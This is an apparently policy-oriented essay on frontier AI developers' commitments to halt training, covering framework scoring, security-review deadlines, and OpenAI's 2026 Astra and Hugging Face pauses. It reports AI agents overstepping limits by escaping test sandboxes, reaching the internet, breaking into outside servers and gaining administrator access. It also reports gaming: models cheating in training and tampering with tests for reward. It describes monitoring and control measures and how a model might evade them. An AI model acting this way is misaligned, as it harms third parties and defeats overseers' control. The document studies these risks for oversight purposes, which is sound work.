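xAI's clause is written for an emergency. The company considers a shutdown when it learns of an imminent threat of serious harm, so a worrying test result would not be enough, and the shutdown applies to a running system. The framework does contain exact numbers for launches. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. But xAI attaches neither number to a halt in training, and it allows that the benefits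 of a release may outweigh the risks that a test identifies.

Discretionary wording gives companies a legal advantage. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A violation is much harder to prove if the framework says the company "may" halt development rather than "will".

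The halt clauses of OpenAI, Meta and xAI do not require a halt merely because a reviewer has failed to confirm the company's security. OpenAI has since moved closer to such a requirement. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and in August it promised to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage, so a model needs a favourable finding to advance. The review does not by itself stop training within the research stage, and OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its safety group, which leaves open whether they will be.

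### How the halt clauses scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They read only the published frameworks and scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for most criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked every score for consistency. The weighted totals ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

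One of the criteria requires a company to commit to pausing development, deployment or both if the required level of safeguards "cannot be shown to have been satisfied", and to continuing the pause until its controls are sufficient. The company must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a released model. The quoted wording puts the burden of proof on the developer for every kind of safeguard, including security.

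Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on this criterion, at 50 per cent. Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 25 per cent, Google DeepMind and Naver 10 per cent, and Cohere zero.

The four leaders fell short for different reasons. OpenAI did not say how it would withdraw a released model. Anthropic was firm about training but promised only to "act promptly" to reduce the risk from a model it had already deployed. Meta's halt depended on the word "uniquely". The researchers called xAI's commitment heavily hedged, and its clause does not cover training at all, so it is hard to see why xAI scored as high as OpenAI.

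METR recorded whether each company's policy contained a condition for halting development, while Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded how firm and complete the condition was. A company can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. METR found a condition in Google DeepMind's policy but not in xAI's, and Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind's 10 per cent.

A company's overall score is a poor measure of its readiness to halt, because the halt criterion makes up only about 3 per cent of the total. The scores are also based on documents, and a company may halt without having promised to, or break a promise to halt. Anthropic's 50 per cent is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally.

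### Astra, August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal tests over the preceding few days had shown large advances in programming and hacking, and that the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after considering these results and expert opinion. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High.

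A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws as described earlier, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI did not claim that Astra could do either, but it paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this was possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

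OpenAI acted earlier than its halt clause required but paused less work. The clause applies once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI acted when it thought this was only possible. The clause also requires a halt to further development, but OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet the new requirements. It may have regarded those requirements as the Critical standard that the clause required it to specify, in which case the clause no longer required a full halt. OpenAI did not explain this in its announcement.

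On 18 August, OpenAI listed the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as separate reasons for slowing down. It stated that Astra had played no part in the break-in. Better isolation of OpenAI's test environments could address the security failure, but only further tests could establish what Astra could do.

OpenAI reported the results of those tests on 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. It had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but its training data may have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during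 the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. In the browser, opening a single file let the attacker run commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control.

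If OpenAI had waited for all this evidence before acting, it could have kept developing a Critical model under its earlier controls for more than three weeks. The 7 August alarm was correct, at least by the company's own assessment, but one case is weak evidence of how often such alarms would be false.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A halting rule can err by stopping safe work (a false alarm) or by letting dangerous work continue (a missed alarm). Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the harm from a false alarm, and *M* the harm from a missed alarm. Halting is better when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed alarm does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should stop whenever the probability of danger is above 5 per cent, but if the two do equal harm, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

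The possibility of theft raises *M*, because a developer can resume work after a needless halt but cannot take back stolen weights. *F* is also not small. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures in August. It also argues that models such as Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so a needless delay may leave other people's systems exposed for longer.

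The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If a developer tests twelve versions of its models in a year, and each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46 per cent. The developer could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it halts, but it would then miss more real dangers, and only better tests reduce both kinds of error.

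Suppose that, of 100 security reviews, 60 confirm the developer's security, 10 find a serious flaw and 30 reach no finding. Suppose the security is in fact adequate in 24 of those 30 cases. A rule that halts work only after a failed review stops 10 developers and misses 6 others whose security is inadequate. A rule that requires confirmation stops those 6 as well, but also halts 24 developers needlessly. Security is inadequate in 20 per cent of the cases with no finding, so requiring confirmation is worthwhile if missing an inadequate developer does more than four times as much harm as a needless halt. That condition seems easy to meet for a model that could help to kill large numbers of people, but it is less clearly met for a model whose theft would mainly hurt the company's profits.

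A rule can also make false alarms less disruptive by stopping less at first. For example, OpenAI's internal monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is still on those who want to continue, but a false alarm interrupts only one activity, not the rest of the company's work.

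### The incentive not to look

A rule triggered by test results gives a developer a reason to avoid testing. Lowfield's window opened when its testers reported their results. If managers had postponed the test until May, the window would have opened in May, and Lowfield could have trained for two more months without breaking its policy.

Developers have more reason to leave a model untested if an unclear result also triggers a halt. Suppose that, before the test, Lowfield's managers expect a 50 per cent chance of a clearly safe result, a 30 per cent chance of an unclear one and a 20 per cent chance that the model clearly crosses the threshold. If only a clear crossing triggers a halt, testing carries a 20 per cent risk of a halt. If an unclear result triggers one too, the risk is 50 per cent.

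Once a window is open, a rule that requires confirmation instead gives a developer good reason to let its reviewer in early and provide full access, because it must halt without the reviewer's signature. Under a rule that halted work only for a security failure, the developer would do better to keep the reviewer away. The temptation not to look therefore arises mostly during model testing, before any window has opened.

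The usual way to remove a developer's incentive to delay a test is to fix the test dates in advance and treat a missed test as though the model had crossed the threshold. Fixed dates are not enough by themselves, because a company may train a much stronger model between them. Stelling and colleagues therefore looked for two schedules, one based on time and one on the growth of the computing power used in training. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had both and scored 100 per cent. Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Microsoft promised to test at least every six months.

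Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on this point. OpenAI scored zero, although it had the highest mark, 90 per cent, for its methods of drawing out a model's full abilities. Its framework thus explained well how the company would test a model but did not commit it to a regular testing schedule.

Mandatory test dates stop a developer from skipping the test, but it can still run a poor one. It could choose easy questions, give the testers few tools, or hand them an early version of the model. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since no company scored above 25 per cent for letting third parties vet its testing methods. A rule could treat any test that outsiders have not vetted as inconclusive. If an inconclusive result also triggers a halt, the developer would have a reason to let outsiders vet its tests.

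## Why set a deadline, and why four weeks

Lowfield had 28 days from its testers' report to get its security confirmed. No published law, company policy or proposal appears to contain this four-week rule, so the figure is best treated as a number that anyone writing such a rule would have to choose and defend.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives companies that sign it four weeks to confirm their safety framework after they notify the European Commission about a model. The notice concerns a model that meets the EU's threshold for "systemic risk", according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The framework is a document describing measures that the company has taken or plans to take, so a company could confirm it on time while much of the security was still only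 planned. The clause does not require companies to stop training if they miss the deadline.

A more recent proposal from Anthropic's chief executive comes closer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his call for a law that would stop developers from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This wording includes a trigger and a halt but leaves open how long a developer may take to show the improvements.

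### Why allow any time at all

Some proposals need no deadline because they require the security first. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR does not present as its ideal, requires a company to reach SL3 before developing certain models. These include models that succeed half the time on hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) similarly concludes that a developer without the required protections would probably have to pause as soon as warning signs appeared, before any model had the dangerous ability.

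This is safer than a four-week window if the developer can predict the ability. Lowfield could not, and learned what its model could do only after training it. It may also have had good security that nobody had tested to the required standard. A four-week window gives a developer in this position a limited time to test whether its security meets that standard.

### Why silence counts as evidence

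If the deadline passes without a signature, that is evidence of bad security, because a developer with good security is more likely to have the signature by then. The faster reviews usually confirm good security, the stronger this evidence is. But the reviewer may also just need more time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 developers are in Lowfield's position, 70 with adequate security and 30 without. Within four weeks, the review confirms adequate security at 56 of the 70 (80 per cent) and at none of the 30. On day 28, the other 44 developers have no signature, and 30 of them have inadequate security. The chance that any one of the 44 has inadequate security is therefore 68 per cent, up from 30 per cent at the start of the four weeks.

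More generally, let *p* now stand for the chance, when the window opens, that the developer's security is adequate. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that the review would have confirmed adequate security by time *t*. If there is still no confirmation at that time, Bayes' rule gives the chance that security is inadequate as

(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + *p* × (1 − *F*(*t*)))

In the example, *p* is 0.7 and *F* is 0.8 at four weeks. A slow review might have confirmed only 30 per cent of the adequate developers by then. That leaves 79 developers without a signature, of whom 30 are inadequate, so the chance rises only to 38 per cent. The table continues the example for both kinds of review, again with invented values of *F*.

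| Weeks since the trigger | Quick review: *F* | Chance security is inadequate | Slow review: *F* | Chance security is inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 40% | 0.10 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 68% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 81% | 0.65 | 55% |
| 12 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.80 | 68% |

These figures count every developer without a signature, including those where the reviewer has already found a serious flaw. If the quick reviewer has found flaws at 20 of the 30 inadequate developers by day 28, only 24 developers are still waiting for a finding, and 10 of those (42 per cent) are inadequate. The lack of a finding is weaker evidence of bad security if the reviewer would probably have found any serious flaw by now.

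A deadline also makes a missing signature more informative. Without a deadline, a well-protected company has little reason to hurry, and an unfinished review may mean only that its engineers were busy. If development must halt on day 28 unless the reviewer has signed off, the same company has a strong reason to open its systems to the reviewer on day 1. *F* therefore rises, and a company that still has no signature is more likely to have a real problem.

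Developers could fairly object that a missed deadline may be the reviewer's fault. If the security firm's lead tester falls ill in the first week and nobody replaces her, the missing signature is almost no evidence about Lowfield's servers, and the chance of inadequate security stays close to 30 per cent. Lowfield would still have to halt. A rule-writer can reduce this unfairness by requiring a substitute reviewer, but can't remove it without letting unconfirmed work continue.

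### How likely a problem has to be

Whether a 68 per cent chance of inadequate security justifies a halt depends on what the halt would cost and how much loss it would prevent. Let *C* be the cost of halting for a week, and *L* the average loss from theft that the halt would prevent if security is inadequate. If *q* is the chance that security is inadequate, another week's halt saves *q* × *L* on average and costs *C*. The developer should therefore halt when *q* exceeds *C* / *L*. This is the same comparison as for false alarms, except that here the developer bears the cost of the halt whether or not security is inadequate.

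Suppose a week's halt costs $50 million and would avert an average loss of $100 million if security is inadequate. A developer that is still unconfirmed should then halt once the chance that its security is inadequate passes 50 per cent. In the example, the chance reaches that level when the review has had time to confirm 57 per cent of adequate developers, which takes about three weeks with the quick review and about seven with the slow one. A four-week deadline would therefore be about a week late with the quick review and about three weeks early with the slow one.

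The calculation treats each week separately, which is reasonable if work is easy to stop and restart. But if restarting a large training run took ten days of engineering, a developer would want stronger evidence before stopping it.

Letting each developer apply the formula to its own case, instead of fixing a date, creates two problems. The developer would have to estimate *p*, *F*, *C* and *L* in the week when a high answer would stop its most valuable work. It also bears most of *C*, while much of *L* would fall on people outside the company, so if it considered only its own interests, it would halt later than the public would want. A date fixed in advance will be wrong in many individual cases, but nobody can extend it on day 27 by revising an estimate.

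### What may continue during the window

A window may not be justified if the model is dangerous enough. If a week's halt still costs $50 million but would avert an average loss of $500 million when security is inadequate, the developer should halt whenever the chance of inadequate security exceeds 10 per cent. That chance was already 30 per cent on the first day, so there should be no window.

Interim measures can make a window defensible by reducing the loss that a halt would prevent. If they cut the expected loss by four-fifths, *L* falls from $500 million to $100 million, and the threshold returns to 50 per cent.

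Anthropic's earlier policy covered cases where a model needed the ASL-3 standard but the company could not meet it at once. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer could then approve interim measures, which had to provide the same level of assurance as the full standard but could be quicker or simpler to put in place. For security, the policy's example was storing the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network that met the standard. For deployment, Anthropic could block some of the model's answers or use a weaker model for dangerous subjects. In the meantime, it would not train any model that matched or exceeded the capabilities of the one it could not yet protect. If no interim measure was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. This procedure no longer applies because Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training in February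 2026, as Axios noted.

A developer that still needs a window to secure all its systems can meet the condition of equal assurance by securing a smaller system that a reviewer can check quickly. Lowfield might need months to secure every system its engineers use, but it could move one model to a small, isolated cluster in days, and a reviewer could inspect the cluster within a week. The measures that Lowfield took on 1 March, cutting staff access and postponing the launch, would not have met Anthropic's condition, because nobody had shown how much they reduced the risk.

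Under a rule modelled on Anthropic's procedure, Lowfield could use the four weeks to repair its security, run the reviewer's tests and study the new model inside the isolated cluster. It could also keep selling its older models and train weaker ones. But it would have to stop training the next, stronger model, while the simple form of the rule allows that training to continue until day 28.

OpenAI was stricter still with Astra in August 2026. Any Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls had to stop immediately, with no window to comply. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and extra monitoring. When OpenAI began moving work into the more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. A rule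 with a window could use the same order, so that the work most likely to reduce the danger continues or resumes first.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's procedure for security alerts has the same structure as the four-week rule but a much shorter deadline. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the safety, security and research teams can't rule out a serious alert within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and the pause.

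The alert is the trigger, the half-hour is the window, and a conclusive finding that nothing is wrong is the confirmation. If no such finding arrives in time, a pause follows for the same reason as before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 950 of every 1,000 alerts are false and that staff can clear 90 per cent of the false ones within the half-hour. They clear 855, which leaves 95 false alerts and 50 real ones. An alert that is still uncleared therefore has a 34 per cent chance of being real, up from 5 per cent when it was first raised.

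Half an hour is long enough for staff to investigate one activity, and the deadline has to be short because an AI agent that has escaped its test environment can do damage within an hour. A security review, however, has to cover a whole company, including its staff, and the halt that follows costs far more.

The rule applies to RL training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since 7 August, it has also applied to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

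The rule has weaknesses that a longer deadline could share. The people who decide whether an alert is false work for OpenAI, and some of them belong to the research teams whose work would stop. The rule's wording is also softer than some press accounts suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the procedures call for the teams to "immediately pause the training run", but OpenAI wrote only that they are "expected to pause the activity". The deadline also starts to run only if monitoring detects something. Fortune cited research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals, so a model might break a rule without setting off an alert.

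### How four weeks compares with other periods

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order that provides for a voluntary 30-day government review of frontier models, tied to their public release. According to SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, the government had originally wanted 90 days, and the industry was reportedly looking for 14. A compromise between those positions is not evidence of how long a review takes. Klaas Meinke of the company Hadrian argued that 30 days was enough because the risks, such as bioweapons and hacking, are familiar, and the tests are fairly straightforward once a framework exists. His argument is about testing models, and it applies less well to reviewing a company's security, because each company may have a different network and different exceptions to the rules.

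Amodei's November essay urged Congress to set a longer period, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their frontier models to train the next generation, which would leave more time for safety tests and better security. Anthropic itself chose to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

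Both of these are waiting periods, which become stricter when lengthened from 30 to 90 days. The same change makes a confirmation window looser, because work continues until the window closes.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that a fixed period is the right goal. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that slowing down means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. The halt in a four-week rule fits this view because it lasts as long as the developer needs. The four-week window before the halt is fixed, which does not fit her view, but a developer that could also take "enough time" before halting could keep working for as long as the review lasted.

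The case for four weeks depends on how long a competent review takes. A reviewer who already knows the company might spend one week on what has changed since the last visit, two weeks attacking the systems, and a last week repeating the successful attacks after repairs. That timetable is plausible for SL3. For SL4, the best evidence would come from a government team that might visit once a quarter, so many developers with adequate security would still be waiting on day 28. The lack of confirmation would then be as uninformative as in the slow review.

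OpenAI's security work over the summer provides a little evidence of how quickly a company can make repairs. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks while it hardened its research environments, attacked them in tests and extended its monitoring. On 18 August, 11 days after it announced the stricter controls for Astra, a significant number of Astra workloads still needed upgrades. A large company can apparently do much of this work within four weeks, but OpenAI judged its own progress, and an outside review would have taken additional time.

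### How developers could get round a deadline

A four-week deadline can be enforced only if everyone agrees when it starts. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*, a Reuters story, notes that OpenAI did not answer questions about when its two-week slowdown had begun. In the case of Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August that the model might be Critical and on 1 September that it was. Four weeks would have ended on 4 September if counted from the first announcement, and on 29 September if counted from the second. A company in this position could sincerely argue that its early results were preliminary and that the later date should count.

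The simplest remedy is to count the deadline from an event that someone outside the company can date. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does this for its framework deadline, which runs from the company's notice to the Commission. A company could still send the notice late, so the rule would also need to require notice within a set time after a given test result, such as two working days, and let the reviewer see when the test was run.

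Extensions are harder to refuse, because the developer will often have a good argument. On day 27 it can say that the review has gone more slowly than anyone expected, so the missing signature proves little. If the review has in fact been slow, the developer is right by the formula. But it can make the same argument on day 55, and so can a developer that has been obstructing the reviewer. A rule could allow one extension of fixed length, which only the reviewer could request, and only for a delay the developer did not cause. It could also require tighter interim measures during the extra time, so that the developer gains less from the extension. Anthropic has reserved the right to extend its own delay in training if it is not satisfied with its progress by January 2027, but that extension would prolong the stop, so outsiders have less reason to distrust it.

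If the deadline holds, the pressure moves to the reviewer. A reviewing firm that knows its client will lose $50 million a week without a signature may sign after seeing only part of the evidence. In the example of 100 developers, suppose a rushed reviewer still signs for 56 of the 70 adequate ones but also for 12 of the 30 inadequate ones. Of the 68 developers with signatures, 12, or 18 per cent, are then inadequate and free to carry on. A missing signature also becomes weaker evidence of inadequate security, because 18 of the 32 developers without one are inadequate, or 56 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when the reviewer was careful. If the reviewer signed for good and bad security equally often, 30 per cent of each group would be inadequate, and the deadline would only delay some developers at random.

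A longer window would relieve some of this pressure, and so would letting the reviewer start before the trigger. The rule could also require the reviewer to publish, next to its signature, a list of the tests it completed by day 28, so that readers could see whether it had skipped the hardest ones.

Finally, the danger can grow during the window. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows by about 17 per cent in four weeks, or about 38 per cent over eight weeks if the developer gets a four-week extension. A reviewer could spend a month confirming that security was adequate for the model the company had on day 1, then approve it when the company has a somewhat more capable model.

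The 17 per cent is an average across successive models, and one company's progress is less even. Its models may not improve for three weeks, until a training run finishes. The average can also change. WPXI reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A window of fixed length would then allow about twice as much progress as the year before, so the length needs regular review. Anthropic's old ban on training equal or stronger models would prevent most of this progress inside the company during the window, although engineers could still make the existing model more capable by giving it better tools.

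## What stops and what continues during a halt

When its four weeks ran out, Lowfield suspended training of its next model and shut off its staff's access to the new model it had already built. It kept selling its older models and left the new model's weights on its servers. Whether these were the right choices depends on which risk the company wanted to remove: theft of the weights it already has, the creation of more valuable weights for a thief to take, or harm done by a model itself, such as breaking into another company's systems.

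### Activity by activity

| What stops | Theft of existing weights | Creation of more valuable weights | Harmful actions by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Little effect | Prevents most of it | Little effect |
| RL runs | Little effect, unless the model could attack the company's own defences | Prevents the gains from RL | Prevents those that happen in training |
| Tests with tools | Little effect, with the same exception | No direct effect | Prevents those that happen in tests |
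| Internal deployment | Closes some routes | Slows it, if staff use the model for research | Prevents those inside the company |
| Public access | Closes some routes | Little effect | Prevents misuse by customers |
| Storage of the weights | Prevents it, if every copy goes | Removes a starting point for further training | Prevents all of them |

Stopping pretraining does the most to limit what a thief could take in future, because pretraining is the stage that turns a set of random numbers into a model. A model in pretraining only predicts text and has no tools, so it can do little harm. But developers save copies of the weights throughout a run in case of a crash, and a halt doesn't make the last copy any harder to steal. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed part of its pretraining in late 2026 to strengthen its safeguards.

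RL also makes a model more capable, but the model runs code and operates software as it learns, so it can do damage before anyone has finished testing it. On 26 May 2026, during RL experiments on several research models, an agent reached the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Training can also make such behaviour more common. In one run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, agents searched for hidden files and probed network settings more and more often as training went on. OpenAI found that the run had reinforced this kind of cheating, and thought this might have made the model more likely to cheat in its later tests.

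Testing leaves a model's weights unchanged, so stopping tests does not make a company's next model less valuable. Tests can still be very dangerous, because testers remove some of a model's safeguards when they want to see its full abilities. Tests can also endanger the weights. By 19 July, agents from OpenAI's hacking tests had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI mentions no theft of weights in its account, but an agent with that much control might create a way to reach them. While tests are stopped, however, the developer learns nothing more about its model, and it may need that knowledge to end the halt. Anthropic took the narrower step of temporarily suspending some of the tests that gave its models internet access, as Exame also reports.

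Employees use a model through accounts and computers that a thief could take over, so ending internal deployment closes some routes to the weights. It also slows work on the next model if researchers rely on this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model the company had released to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. But internal use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when a few employees used it. OpenAI paused their access, used the failures to write new tests and improve monitoring, and restored limited access.

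Closing public access does relatively little to prevent theft, since customers never hold the weights. It would let the developer clear copies from the machines that serve customers and stop rivals from training their own models on its answers, but it would also end the model's revenue. Anthropic told Axios that a model is not safe just because the public cannot use it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

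### Protecting weights that already exist

Lowfield could stop all of this work and still have its new model stolen. Suppose a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing it each week (an invented figure). If the company halts training for twelve weeks but leaves the model where it is, the chance of theft over that period is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent, the same as if training had continued.

A training halt can help indirectly, because engineers can rebuild a shared system more easily when no run depends on it, and the company can give them more help. OpenAI moved staff onto security, safety and alignment work during its halt. If Lowfield did the same, and the repairs halved the weekly chance of theft from the fifth week on, the chance of theft over twelve weeks would fall to 8 per cent. Reducing it much further would require action on the weights themselves.

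The quickest measure is to cut access. Lowfield could cancel most people's and programs' permissions within hours and restore them as quickly, but this would interrupt whatever research they were doing. Cutting access does not stop an intruder who already controls the storage system. Encryption might, if the company keeps the key somewhere else, but then nobody can run the model except on special hardware of the kind RAND recommends for SL4. By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that led the Hugging Face break-in and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

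Lowfield could also take every copy of the model offline. It would first have to find them all, including backups and partly trained versions, then move the weights to disks with no network connection, lock the disks away and wipe the copies on its servers. The disks cost very little, since a handful can hold several terabytes, but nobody could use the model while it was in storage, and a thief who got into the room could carry the disks out in a bag.

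Continuing to work on a model is much more expensive if it is offline. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. He doubted that the extra security would justify the burden, at least for a company that did this alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

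OpenAI took a less drastic step in October 2026, after an agent in training had again reached the internet. It resumed training its most advanced models without live internet access and gave them a large store of saved web pages instead. OpenAI did this to contain its models, but a closed cluster should also make it harder to get weights out. Closing a cluster completely is difficult. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had kept a few connections after July for metrics, logging and authentication. Its own test agents found flaws in almost all of those services, which gave them limited forms of internet access.

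Deleting every copy the company holds is the only measure that permanently rules out a later theft, though it does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen. To get the model back, the company would have to train it again, which would cost nearly $200 million for a model like Gemini Ultra. A developer whose model has misbehaved also has a reason to keep it, because it can't study a model it has destroyed. Anthropic's earlier policy therefore treated deletion as a fallback for when no interim measure was good enough.

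### OpenAI's August 2026 halt

The halt that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 was several overlapping stops, some of which had begun in July. It came after OpenAI had resumed hacking tests too early. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The people in charge had not understood that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. By 8 July agents had regained internet access, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

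The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. The table shows what it stopped over the following weeks.

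| Activity | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Stopped them immediately after the incident | A limited way of running code fairly soon, then one workload at a time |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Stopped it for two weeks, on dates it did not give | By 18 August, on a smaller scale |
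| The largest planned RL run | Held it back | 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security standard | Stopped it on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | As each workload met the standard |
| Smaller experimental training runs | Held some back | Some were still waiting on 1 September |
| Pretraining | Announced no stop | |
| Customer products | Let them continue | |

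OpenAI aimed these stops mainly at harmful actions by its models, which is why it concentrated on RL and tools and did not announce a stop to pretraining after a break-in by a model. A company worried chiefly about theft would have chosen differently, since a thief could have stolen a newly pretrained model whether or not it had tools. OpenAI also tightened control of its weights, with stronger encryption for Astra and new limits on who could access them.

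According to Fortune, the halt was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Experts told the magazine that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the cost of delaying research, which may well have been higher.

Monitoring had a continuing overhead of roughly 20 per cent, which applied only to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI said the overhead varied widely between workloads. If monitored work made up a third of the company's total computing, for example, monitoring would add about 7 per cent to the total.

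Better monitoring might have made much of the halt unnecessary. OpenAI's monitors had not covered the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the company made that estimate itself, after using what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors. The monitors may do worse against a new kind of breach.

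Anthropic did not think it needed a similar halt, telling Axios that its safeguards prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might call for one. That claim was hard to accept in full. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* notes that Anthropic had recently found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and got into real systems. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a configuration error and saw no sign that any model had deliberately tried to escape.

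### Exempting safety and security research

Stopping all work on a model would also stop the work most likely to end the halt. While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller training runs and tests to study how its models behaved and whether its new safeguards held. Security teams also need to keep working with models during a halt. OpenAI's test agents could find the flaws in its remaining internet connections only because the company let strong models attack its systems.

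The objection is that research meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable. In August, OpenAI listed its alignment methods for RL runs on its most capable models, including better reward models, which score a model's work during training, and training that discourages a model from exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. Suppose a coding model earns rewards by tampering with the tests of its programs. If better scoring stops this, the model has to learn to write programs that work. In this case, making the model more honest inevitably makes it a better programmer too.

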